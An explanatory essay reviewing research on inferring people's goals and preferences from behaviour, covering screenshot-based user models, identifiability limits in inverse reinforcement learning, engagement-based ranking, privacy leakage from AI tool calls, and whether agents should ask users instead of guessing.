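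A digital assistant may need to know more about a person than their current task. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that uses all of a person's activity on a computer to learn about them. It takes a screenshot when the person types or clicks, and a vision model describes what is on the screen. A language model then proposes statements about the person, each with a reason and a confidence from 1 to 10. If somebody opens a wedding invitation, the system might give a confidence of 10 that they have been invited to a wedding and a confidence of 4 that they need to buy or rent a suit.

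For each new statement, the system looks up related ones and may revise them. In one example, it has recorded with a confidence of 6 that the user sometimes looks at ice cream recipes while writing. After screenshots show the user sending recipes to a colleague during a meeting, it revises the statement to say that ice cream recipes regularly distract the user, with a confidence of 10. The model assigns these numbers itself. It never calculates how probable the screenshots would be under a rival explanation, for example that the colleague had asked for a recipe.

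To test the system, 18 people ran it on their last 200 emails and judged 76% of a sample of its statements accurate, including every statement with the highest confidence. In a smaller test, five people ran it on their computers for five days and judged 79% of the sampled statements accurate.

The researchers also measured calibration, meaning how well the stated confidence matched the results. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence (from 0 to 1) and the outcome (1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false), so lower is better. The system scored 0.17 on the emails, slightly better than the 0.18 it would have scored by giving every statement a confidence of 76%. It scored 0.28 on the screenshots, worse than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 50% always gives. Given these comparisons, Shaikh and colleagues' description of the system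 as well calibrated seems generous. Most of the error came from true statements with low confidence, which is safer than high confidence in false ones. The confidence values may still help to rank the statements, but an application shouldn't treat them as probabilities.

The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret because some statements, such as the system's claim that one participant valued their privacy, are true of almost everybody. A useful baseline would be the accuracy of statements written from a stranger's emails. The study compared only versions of the system that used the participant's own emails, and even the simplest, which considered one email at a time, was 74% accurate. The full system's clearer advantages were that its confidence ratings were more accurate and that people preferred its statements.

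In one error, the system took the contents of a phishing email as evidence of the interests of the participant who had received it, with fairly high confidence. An inbox contains many messages that its owner neither wrote nor wanted, much as a cave contains bones that no hominin carried in. The system needs to identify who was responsible for a trace before inferring what that person wanted, but it has no separate step for this.

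### Reaching for motives

Two later systems, built on newer models, try to infer people's motives from their actions. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to group observations from at least four days of screenshots and look for motives that would connect them. The model looks for patterns and tensions first within each day, then across days. One observation can support several conclusions. Taking on administrative tasks, for example, might suggest that someone overcommits or that they are putting off harder work, depending on what else they did.

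Nine people rated statements from this system and from the General User Model on a scale from −3 to 3. The new system averaged 1.17 for revealing something important about who the person was, and the older one averaged −0.37. For accuracy, the new system averaged 1.30 and the older one 1.72, a difference that was not statistically significant. The lower accuracy rating roughly fits Hawkes's ladder, in which claims become less reliable as they get more ambitious, but nine people are too few to measure such a loss. The errors often concerned meaning. One man agreed that cooking with friends took time from his research but didn't accept that this was a problem. A student whom the system had observed only during spring break said its statements described who she was that week.

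In *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) tried to infer people's long-term goals. Their system, Tempo, uses Gemini 3 Flash to group clicks and keystrokes into short actions, actions into recurring activities, and activities into what psychologists call personal strivings. Fourteen people used it for a week and rated 80% of the strivings positively for accuracy, a high share for goals that may take years to achieve.

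But versions of Tempo without some of its main parts were rated almost as accurate. Participants gave positive accuracy ratings to 79% of the strivings from a version without background information about the participants, and to the same share from one that also skipped the intermediate levels. These parts mattered more for other ratings. Participants thought the set of strivings represented their lives better when Tempo used the intermediate levels, and background information raised positive ratings for how well the strivings reflected their priorities from 73% to 87%.

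That background came from a questionnaire that participants filled in at the start about their priorities in work, relationships, health and other areas. A system given someone's priorities can produce goals they will recognise whatever is on their screen. One participant was amazed that Tempo had identified their "sense of purpose", but it isn't clear how much the screenshots contributed. Another thought that some strivings were mundane actions interpreted to fit the questionnaire. The background information may then count twice, once as evidence in itself and again by influencing how the screenshots are interpreted, as a confession can when a fingerprint examiner hears about it before comparing the prints.

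Sapkota and colleagues accept that screenshots can't always show the goal behind an action. Someone who compares rents in another city and looks up its schools may want a stable home for a growing family or to leave a place where they no longer belong. More data and better models won't always reveal which, so Tempo lets people rewrite the goals it has inferred.

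## Can different goals produce the same behaviour?

Different goals can lead someone to compare rents in another city or put a fresh battery in a toy train. For the simplified worlds used in inverse reinforcement learning, mathematicians can list every goal that would produce the same behaviour, which gives equifinality an exact form. Whether the differences between those goals matter depends on the purpose of the inference.

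### The part that behaviour leaves open

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, such as a 73% chance of leaving a room. A reward function, r(s,a), gives the reward for taking action a in state s. A discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.5, a reward of 1 is worth 0.5 if it comes one step later and 0.25 if two steps later.

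Suppose an agent is approximately rational, like Alice, but chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/temperature), where Q discounts later payments. A temperature of 1 gives Alice's rule, and a higher temperature makes the agent's choices more random.

Now give an observer everything except the reward: the exact policy, the discount factor, the temperature and the way each action changes the state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that this is still not enough. If a reward r fits the behaviour, so does

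r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s)

where s' is the next state, E is an average over the states that might come next, and Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. No other rewards fit. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with essentially the same result in 2002. Computer scientists call the change from r to r' potential shaping.

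The added terms cancel over time. Each step adds Φ of the state the agent reaches, discounted by one step, and the following step takes the same amount away:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Only the term for the starting state is left, and the agent can't change where it started. Every plan from that state gains or loses the same amount, so the differences between plans stay the same.

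Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are n × k unknown rewards. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n unknowns undetermined, one value of Φ for each state. Watching for longer improves the estimates of the probabilities but adds no equations, much as adding living species to a tree could not distinguish between Louca and Pennell's histories.

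Perfect rationality would make goals even harder to infer from behaviour. If an agent always takes the best action, we learn which action is best but not by how much. If it occasionally takes the second-best action, we can also infer how close the two are in value.

### Two rewards for the same two rooms

Take two rooms, A and B, with a door between them. In each room the agent can stay or move, γ is 0.5 and the temperature is 1. Reward 1 pays 1 for any action that ends in B. Setting Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 2 turns it into reward 2:

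| Action | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 + 0.5 × 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Move from A to B | 1 | 1 + 0.5 × 2 − 0 = 2 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 1 + 0.5 × 2 − 2 = 0 |
| Move from B to A | 0 | 0 + 0.5 × 0 − 2 = −2 |

Reward 1 might describe someone who enjoys being in B, and reward 2 someone who enjoys arriving there, gets nothing from staying and hates to leave. If the agent moves from A to B and stays, reward 1 gives 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which adds up to 2, and reward 2 gives 2 at once. If it goes to B, comes straight back and then stays in A, each reward totals 1. Under either reward, the agent moves with probability 0.73 when it is in A and stays with probability 0.73 when it is in B. Nobody could tell from a record of its movements, however long, which reward it had.

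Then somebody blocks the door, so that both actions in A leave the agent in A. Suppose each action keeps its immediate reward, so that trying the door still gives 1 under reward 1 and 2 under reward 2. The agent's choice no longer affects its future, so only the immediate rewards matter. "Move" gives 1 more than "stay" under reward 1 and 2 more under reward 2, so the agent tries the door with probability 0.73 or 0.88, respectively.

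Changing the agent's patience also distinguishes the rewards. If the door stays open but γ rises to 0.9, an agent in A with reward 1 still moves with probability 0.73, while one with reward 2 moves with probability 0.55.

The blocked door reveals another gap in the evidence. "Move" always worked in the original rooms, so nobody could tell whether the agent was rewarded for the action or for reaching B. If all rewards, including the shaping terms, depend on the room the agent actually reaches, both actions in the blocked room earn nothing under either reward function, and the agent chooses at random. This fits a 1999 result by Andrew Ng and colleagues, which Cao and colleagues discuss: shaping that depends on the state actually reached leaves the best plans unchanged in every environment. The problem arises when rewards are attached to actions whose consequences later change.

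### Getting what you want, or failing to avoid it

Potential shaping is the only ambiguity left if the observer knows how the agent turns goals into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

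A rational agent that wants to be in B will usually go there, and so will a perfectly anti-rational agent that wants to avoid B, because it always does the opposite of what would achieve its goal. Reversing both the reward and the planner gives the same policy, just as multiplying a number by −1 twice gives the same number. The two agents act alike in every environment, so blocking the door wouldn't help tell them apart, and the likelihood ratio between them is always 1.

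Simplicity hardly favours the rational account over the anti-rational one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. Once someone has written that program for the rational agent, adding a couple of minus signs turns it into the program for the anti-rational one.

Some absurd accounts are even simpler. One describes a person who wants nothing and whose planning process always produces the observed behaviour. Another describes a person who is rewarded only for taking the actions they do take. Written as programs, both are close to the shortest possible, because any account must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and these contain little more. A realistic account is probably longer. For example, seeing an irrelevant number can change what people will pay for something, and the account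 would have to specify why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Always choosing the simplest account would then give the wrong answer.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic accounts are longer, and they support this with examples instead of a proof. Program length also depends on the programming language, so their results apply only to languages they consider reasonable. But the example of the reversed agent doesn't depend on the conjecture.

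Nobody seriously believes that people are perfectly anti-rational, and we can rule this out by assuming only that people tend to get what they want more often than chance would allow. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that even this weak assumption can't be inferred from behaviour alone. They call such assumptions normative, and think people must share many of them because people often agree about who is making a mistake. Sober similarly argued that we can't predict what a designer of the eye would do without independent support for claims about the designer's goals and abilities.

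Less extreme cases are harder to exclude. A man who smokes every day may want to smoke, or he may want to quit but fail each time he tries. If he also buys nicotine patches, the observer has to decide which behaviour reflects his goal and which is a lapse from it.

### Putting human error into the model

Most methods for inferring goals from behaviour assume that people act optimally apart from random noise, but people's real errors are more systematic. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point to extensive evidence that people are sensitive to risk and do not discount the future at a constant rate. Researchers can build more realistic models, but Skalse and Abate doubt that any model will ever be completely right, so they ask which modelling mistakes lead researchers to infer the wrong reward.

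*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that misjudging the amount of noise in an agent's choices only rescales the inferred reward. If an agent chooses one action over another 73% of the time, their rewards may differ by 1 at a temperature (noise level) of 1 or by 10 at a temperature of 10. The order of preference is the same either way.

A wrong discount factor can reverse the inferred order of someone's preferences. Suppose a student watches television instead of revising on 73% of evenings. At a temperature of 1, television must be worth 1 unit more to her than revising. If television is worth 5, revising is worth 4 at the moment she chooses. The benefits of revising come one step later, so with γ = 0.9 they are worth about 4.4 when they arrive, which is less than television. With γ = 0.5 they are worth 8. An assistant that assumed she was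 more patient than she is would conclude that she didn't care much about her exam.

Behaviour alone does not usually reveal the discount factor, which sets how much an agent values later rewards relative to earlier ones. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) therefore treat it as known in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. Even with the right model of impatience, different goals could still produce the same behaviour. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that agents with non-exponential discounting have their own version of potential shaping, a way of changing rewards without changing behaviour.

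According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), earlier work showed that a wrong model of behaviour almost always leads to a wrong inferred reward. Where actions vary continuously, as the angle of a steering wheel does, an arbitrarily small error in the model can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the reward. But these theoretical results concern the worst case. Skalse and Abate cite experiments from 2021 in which wrong models caused large errors, but the errors shrank as the models became more accurate.

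Supervised Reward Inference learns the link between behaviour and reward from examples where the reward is already known, as archaeologists do in actualistic studies. This approach can capture errors that nobody has thought to describe. Its theoretical guarantee assumes that the examples and the new cases involve the same kind of behaviour, so a model trained on rested volunteers might infer the wrong rewards for tired ones.

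A model can closely fit someone's behaviour and still be wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the standard model can fit any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. If the reward for each action is the logarithm of its probability under the policy, the model reproduces the policy exactly, even if the person who produced it was far from rational.

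### Choosing one reward by convention

Economists often get a single answer by fixing some of the payoffs in advance, which is called normalisation. Kang cites John Rust's 1987 model of a manager's decisions about replacing bus engines. The model specifies the payoff from replacing an engine, and economists can then infer the other payoffs from the manager's choices.

In the two rooms, three reasonable-looking conventions pick out three different rewards:

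| Convention | Reward it selects | Chance of trying the blocked door |
|---|---|---|
| Staying put pays nothing | Reward 2 | 0.88 |
| Any action that ends in A pays nothing | Reward 1 | 0.73 |
| Payments depend only on the room the agent is in, and A pays nothing | 2 for any action in B, 0 for any action in A | 0.50 |

All three fit the original behaviour perfectly. Kang correctly stresses that fixing one reward in each state doesn't restrict which policies the model can represent, but the convention determines the prediction for the blocked door. The third convention resembles the one used in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a machine-learning method intended to recover rewards that carry over to new environments. Kang argues that it does so only under further conditions, including that actions have fully predictable effects.

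A normalisation is more than a convention if separate evidence supports it. For example, an invoice can show what a new engine cost. For medical decisions, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* suggests using records of how patients fared under standard care to set the average reward in each state.

### Conclusions that hold for every reward that fits

Researchers can keep the whole feasible set, meaning every reward that fits the evidence, instead of choosing one. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) choose the answer that does best under the least favourable reward in the set.

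Suppose we know that every payment in the two rooms is between −2 and 2. Among the rewards that fit the data, the chance that the agent tries the blocked door ranges from 0.34 to 0.88. On Lazzati and Metelli's approach, the best single prediction is the midpoint, 0.61, which can't be wrong by more than 0.27. They call this worst-case error the uninformativeness of the data for a particular use. A researcher can see from it how much the ambiguity could matter for that use, as a court can from a range of likelihood ratios. If we knew no limits on the payments, the probability could be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the data wouldn't help us predict whether the agent tries the blocked door.

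Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, infer a set of feasible rewards from the behaviour of several imperfect people who share a goal. For each person, the researcher assumes a limit on how far their behaviour might fall short of the best possible, and discards any reward under which it would fall further short. Adding a person can shrink the set but never enlarge it. If the people's behaviour is varied enough, the set can come close to the one a perfect demonstrator would have given, even if none of them is nearly perfect. Kim and colleagues also construct cases where standard methods that fit a single reward stay wrong by a fixed amount, while the possible error of the feasible set becomes arbitrarily small.

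The set always contains a reward that assigns the same value to everything, because no choice is a mistake under such a reward. Kim and colleagues therefore need extra rules for choosing a useful reward from the set. The stated limits on error are also assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann said were unavoidable. A limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward, in which case the guarantee no longer holds, while one loose enough to cover every human failing excludes very little.

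### When beliefs are unknown too

Someone who carries an umbrella on a sunny day may expect rain or may dislike the sun. Even an observer who knows exactly what an agent wants may still be unable to predict its next action, because that also depends on what the agent believes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025). The AI aims for as many good outcomes as possible and has learned exactly how often each treatment works. It then has to treat patients who also take a drug that improves their blood pressure, which affects the outcome.

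Bellot and colleagues describe two sets of beliefs that the AI might have about how blood pressure affects the outcome. Both match everything that happened to the original patients:

| Share of good outcomes | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, under either set of beliefs | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the drug, under the first set | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the drug, under the second set | 80% | 40% |

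The AI would give the new patients treatment 1 if it held the first set of beliefs and treatment 0 if it held the second. We can't tell from the original data which set it holds, because the 40% of patients whose blood pressure was already good may have differed from the others in ways that nobody recorded, such as fitness. We therefore can't tell from their results what would happen if a drug gave everybody good blood pressure.

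An observer can sometimes rule out a decision anyway. In this example, treatment 0 is ruled out if two shares of the original patients add up to more than 1: the share who would have good blood pressure and a good outcome on treatment 1, and the share who would have good blood pressure and a bad outcome on treatment 0. When only 40% have good blood pressure, the sum can't exceed 0.8. If instead 90% had it, treatment 1 worked for 80% of them and treatment 0 failed for 80% of them, the sum would be 0.72 + 0.72 = 1.44, and the observer could be sure the AI would not choose treatment 0. Prediction is safer when the new situation was already common in the old data.

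This result assumes that the AI is right about what the treatments did in the original setting. People are often wrong about the effects of their actions, so inferring their goals requires further assumptions about what they believed.

### Which differences matter for which decision

If beliefs, discounting and the rules of the environment are known, it is possible to say which of the remaining ambiguities would affect a decision:

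| Use of the inferred reward | Potential shaping | Unknown scale and temperature | Reversed reward and planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict what the person will do in the same room | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
| Predict what they will do after the room changes | Can mislead | Harmless | Harmless |
| Choose the best plan for them in the same room | Harmless | Harmless | Can mislead |
| Weigh their wishes against an instruction in the same room | Harmless | Can mislead | Can mislead |

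The reversed agent acts exactly like the original everywhere, so confusing the two never makes a prediction wrong. The confusion matters when someone tries to help, because an assistant that got the sign wrong would take the person to the room they hate.

Potential shaping has nearly the opposite effect. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that all rewards that fit give the same difference in value between any two policies from the same starting state, as long as the environment and discount factor stay the same. An assistant can therefore choose the better plan without knowing which of those rewards is right. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) similarly found that many kinds of data are enough to find the best policy in a fixed environment, but that a very wide range of them are too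 ambiguous for new environments.

Scale starts to matter when two rewards are added together. If the weights the robot inferred in Alice's room were all too small compared with its reward for reaching the purple door, it might break a vase to save a few steps, even though it had correctly inferred that she wanted the vase intact.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a reward function that researchers inferred from 110 million Google Maps trips. Using it to recommend routes improved a measure of route quality by 16% to 24%. Potential shaping, which changes a reward function without changing which behaviour is optimal, matters little if the recommendations cover the same roads under similar conditions.

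The effect of cutting Denmark's tax on new cars was harder to predict from past behaviour, because the tax had long been among the highest in the world and had varied little. Researchers had to infer what car buyers wanted and then calculate what they would do under other tax rates. An arbitrary normalisation can make this kind of calculation misleading.

Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) give the same warning about roads in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*. A reward that reproduces drivers' current routes may not predict what drivers would do after a new toll or a road closure. They argue that researchers can check whether a model has recovered drivers' preferences only with data from a real intervention or from cases where the preferences are already known.

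## What do digital traces leave out, and can asking fill the gap?

Proofs about inferring rewards usually assume a complete record of what an agent did, but phones and computers log only some acts, and people or programs later delete part of the log. Recording bias is the resulting systematic difference between what people do and what the surviving log contains. It is the digital counterpart of the uneven bone loss that misled Dart.

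Suppose a woman spends 40 hours a week on her job and 40 hours with her family. Her laptop records 80% of the work hours and 2% of the family hours. The log then contains 32 hours of work and 0.8 hours of family life, a ratio of 40 to 1. Recording her for a year instead of a week would give the same ratio with a smaller margin of error.

### How acts go missing

Some acts happen away from the device. When Sapkota and colleagues tested Tempo, the system that infers long-term goals from screenshots, participants said that relationships and health were central to their goals. Little of this appeared on their screens, so Tempo's list leaned towards work. All 14 participants used one computer for both work and personal life, and someone who does everything personal on a phone would leave an even more lopsided record. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had a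 similar gap, because its browser extension logged conversations with chatbots but missed those that some participants had on their phones.

A log of choices also contains only options that someone offered. If a canteen never serves curry, a year of receipts can't show that a customer would have chosen it. Goals that people abandon or never attempt are just as hard to see. Someone who wants to play the piano but can't afford one may leave the same trace as someone with no interest in music. One of Tempo's participants said the system would have needed to know about their life before they owned the laptop.

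Tempo also discards screenshots that contain details such as card numbers or health-record identifiers. A second filter blocks pages that the user probably wouldn't want to share, such as a bank's login page. These precautions are sensible, but they would remove much of the evidence that somebody was trying to get out of debt. If Tempo lists no financial goal, that is therefore little evidence that the user has none. Sapkota and colleagues did not measure what the filters removed.

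Finally, people can opt out of being recorded. Sapkota and colleagues recruited 19 people, and five of them dropped out or produced too little data. The remaining 14 were comfortable with AI and willing to have their screens recorded for a week. Tempo also lets users pause recording, and someone looking for a new job might do so whenever they open a job site. The chance that a trace survives then depends on the intention behind it, as it does when a thief sweeps up the crumbs.

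### Does engagement show what people want?

Even a very full record can mislead. Twitter (now X) has ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would engage with them, for instance by replying or lingering. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether users wanted the tweets this ranking chose. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown them and hid those tweets from view. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked about every tweet, including whether the person wanted to see more like it.

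People rated the tweets chosen by the ranking only 0.06 standard deviations higher than those shown in date order (a standard deviation measures how much ratings typically vary). For political tweets, the ranking did 0.18 worse than date order. Its tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24). Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranking, so a company that looked only at time spent would have considered it a clear success.

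Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own. Readers might have welcomed polite tweets from opponents, but they could choose from only about 20 tweets, half of which came from the engagement ranking. Asking people to rate what they are shown doesn't reveal whether they would have preferred something else. The survey also had more ordinary weaknesses, since answering the same questions about 20 tweets is tiring, and the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

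*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a model in which people can make long visits and get little satisfaction from them. It gives the example of a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host may refill the bowl while the guest hopes somebody will take it away.

Their model divides each user into a considered part and an impulsive part. The considered part gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that it still wants more. The impulsive part ignores this and carries on to the next item with probability p. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the person could have been doing. On average:

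items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both lines, the first term covers items that the person wanted, and the second covers items they consumed after they'd had enough. With v = 3 and W = 1, two very different users look alike:

| | q | p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Items per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly considered | 0.75 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
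| Mostly impulsive | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

Swapping p and q leaves the whole distribution of visit lengths unchanged, not just the average, so the likelihood ratio between these two users is exactly 1 no matter how many visits the platform records.

Trying out new content could make matters worse. If the platform made its content more compulsive for the second user, raising p from 0.75 to nearly 0.8, that user's visits would grow from five items to almost six while the net benefit fell to almost nothing. Beyond 0.8, the user would be better off staying away and would abruptly quit. Adding a pause after every item would distinguish the two users. If the pause removed the impulse entirely, the first user's visits would shrink from five items to four, and the second's from five to two.

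Kleinberg and colleagues treat what a person wants on reflection as what they really want. That seems right for someone who keeps eating potato chips against their better judgment, but it is the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann said can't be derived from behaviour alone.

### Choices compared with written instructions

People's choices can be at least as good evidence as their statements. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), Ellis and Huang studied 267 American adults who chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, wrote instructions for an AI that would choose on their behalf, and then made 13 new choices. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74% of the new choices when given only a person's earlier choices, and 71% when given only the instructions. Two earlier choices were enough for it to predict as accurately as it did from the instructions.

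The main difficulty was putting preferences into words. When an AI wrote the instructions, they worked about as well as the choices did. Choices worked better for about half of the people and instructions for a quarter, with no difference for the rest. When people had to pick which of the two AIs would act for them, they picked the more accurate one about as often as they would have by chance.

The gap of three percentage points is small, and the test favours choices because it treated later choices as the right answers. If someone kept picking lotteries they would regret, an AI that copied the mistake would be scored as correct. The participants also saw summary statistics for every lottery and had no endless feed, so impulse probably mattered less than it does on social media.

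How far to trust a statement depends on what it is about. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared people's stated priorities with their ratings of AI answers. The priorities matched how people judged broad qualities of the answers, but on average had almost no relation to measurable features of the text. Specific requests about length, however, did track how much length affected people's ratings. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found that people whose decisions depended on very few factors still reported using more. People may therefore know what matters to them in general but be wrong about how they decide a particular case.

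Economists sometimes combine records of what people chose with their answers about what they would choose. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) explains that recorded choices are real, but that a hidden cause may shape both the choice and the circumstances in which someone makes it. For example, someone who cycles to work may have moved close to the office because they like cycling. Their daily ride then reveals little about what an average person would do at that distance. Researchers can separate the effect of distance from the liking for cycling by asking the cyclist what they would do if they lived ten miles away, although the answer may be wrong.

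### What tool calls disclose

Traces can reveal a lot about who someone is even when they are poor evidence of what that person wants. When an AI assistant uses an outside service, such as a map or a flight search, the service receives a record of the request. In *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026), Duan, Liu and colleagues tested what an observer could infer from these records without seeing the user's conversation.

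In one study, an AI agent carried out four tasks, on travel, health, shopping and career learning, for each of 1,000 invented people with 17 attributes each. Another AI then guessed all 17 attributes from the calls the agent made during one task. It got 26% right, compared with 18% when it guessed without any calls. With the calls from all four tasks linked, it got 33% right.

From one task, the AI correctly guessed a person's citizenship 58% of the time, and their religion and ethnicity each about 50% of the time. Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses, since a few answers fit most people. Only 35 of its 16,000 guesses at directly identifying details (names, phone numbers, email addresses and government identifiers) were correct, and 34 of those were names.

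Most of the useful evidence was in what the agent typed, such as places and budgets. Inferences from the tools' names and the order of the calls were no better than guessing. Adding the services' replies to the agent's requests slightly lowered the score, from 28% to 26%, perhaps because replies also list hotels and products the person didn't want.

When the AI could select only the attributes it thought the calls supported, it was right 46% of the time. An observer who stored those conclusions would have more false ones than true ones, including some about religion or health. Real people might reveal less than these invented ones, because the AI that planned the invented people's tasks had seen their full profiles. But real services can collect requests for years, so real people might also reveal more.

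Even if an inference like this is accurate, a system may not be justified in making it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues in her theory of contextual integrity that the right way to share information depends on the context and purpose. Someone who gives an assistant their travel times to plan a journey hasn't agreed to let a map service infer their religion from those times. Inferred motives can also be more sensitive than the traces behind them. Sapkota and colleagues think that a list of someone's inferred goals may reveal more than any single screenshot, and that developers should protect it as carefully as a password.

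Gebreegziabher and colleagues tried to match consent to purpose. Their browser extension kept browsing history on the user's own computer. If an email suggested that the user had acted on a chatbot's advice, the extension asked the user to share only the relevant browsing from between the conversation and the email. This gives people control over what they share, but it adds to recording bias if the periods they decline to share differ from the ones they share.

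### Watching someone in more than one situation

An AI system has an advantage over archaeologists because the person whose goals it is inferring is usually alive, and it may be able to change the situation and observe that person again.

In the two-room example, blocking the door distinguished an agent that enjoys being in room B from one that only enjoys arriving there, as long as each action kept its reward. The first agent tries the blocked door 73% of the time, and the second 88%. If an agent tries it on 44 of 50 occasions, that result is about 28 times as likely if the agent only enjoys arriving as if it enjoys being there.

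Earlier work had shown that observing an expert in two sufficiently different environments can remove this kind of ambiguity. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents a method for choosing the environments when demonstrations are hard to obtain. The method first tries the available environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the one expected to add the most new information.

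One experiment used sets of 100 small mazes, each with three goals whose values the method had to learn from a simulated expert. A version that chose its own mazes from the beginning did as well after 20 demonstrations as a method that took the mazes in turn did after 100. The version with the trial round, which has a mathematical guarantee, caught up after about 60 demonstrations.

The method often selected mazes in which every goal was walled off. The expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that it placed equal value on every square it could reach. Archaeologists rarely get to observe how people act when their goals are out of reach.

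Choosing environments doesn't help if they all reveal the same thing, and it can't uncover a preference that none of them reveals. Also, the experts were programs that followed the assumed rule of choice exactly. People would find the experiments a nuisance. A robot could learn whether Alice cares about the distant vase by putting it in her way and seeing whether she walks around it, but she would probably prefer to be asked.

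### Asking compared with guessing

*AmbiBench* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested phone-operating agents on 240 tasks in 25 apps, with instructions that ranged from step-by-step to very vague. In one example, the vague instruction was to order a hamburger meal, but the user wanted a Filet-O-Fish meal with a medium Coke Zero and no ice. Another AI played the user and answered the agent's questions from a list of what the user wanted.

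AutoGLM, an agent that couldn't ask questions, completed 65% of the tasks with step-by-step instructions and none of the vague ones. A second agent that couldn't ask also failed every vague task. Fairy, which could ask, completed 26% of the tasks whose instructions left out some details. When the researchers reran those completed tasks without letting Fairy ask, it failed all of them and met only 24% of the user's requirements.

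The test makes guessing look worse than it often is. Sun and colleagues chose user preferences that differed from the apps' default settings, so that an agent couldn't succeed by accepting the defaults. In everyday life, people often want the default. Several of the agents also relied on GPT-4o, which is now far behind the best models.

The agents that could ask seldom asked enough. The better version of Fairy uncovered only 18% of the missing information on average, and the agent that asked least uncovered 2%. But Fairy also asked a larger share of bad questions than the others. Sun and colleagues counted a question as bad if it repeated something already settled, concerned something outside the user's wishes, offered no options, or left a trivial decision to the user, such as whether to press a button.

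Whether a question is worth asking depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a wrong order wastes 10 minutes and a question takes 30 seconds, asking saves time on average whenever the agent's guess has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. This assumes the person knows the answer, as the simulated user always did.

### When the answer may be wrong too

Users could rewrite, delete or merge the goals that Tempo had inferred, or move an activity from one goal to another. In one case, Tempo had interpreted a researcher's messages about ethics approval and paper coordination as an effort to become more visible in the profession, but the researcher was only doing administrative work. Deleting that activity led Tempo to revise the goal it had seemed to support.

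Showing people the steps between the screenshots and the goal helped. Of the 14 participants, 13 thought this view made it clear enough how the system had reached its conclusions, compared with six when they saw only the goals and the screenshots. But one participant could tell that a goal was wrong without knowing what the right one was, and wanted the system to suggest a few alternatives.

Several participants accepted suggested goals without checking the evidence because they found the goals validating. A related tendency is the Barnum effect, in which people take vague descriptions that would fit almost anyone as uniquely true of themselves. Someone's agreement with a description is not evidence for it if they would have agreed just as readily with a rival one. Tempo also treats every correction as fixed until the user changes it, so a correction that flatters the user could persist despite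 a lot of behaviour that contradicts it.

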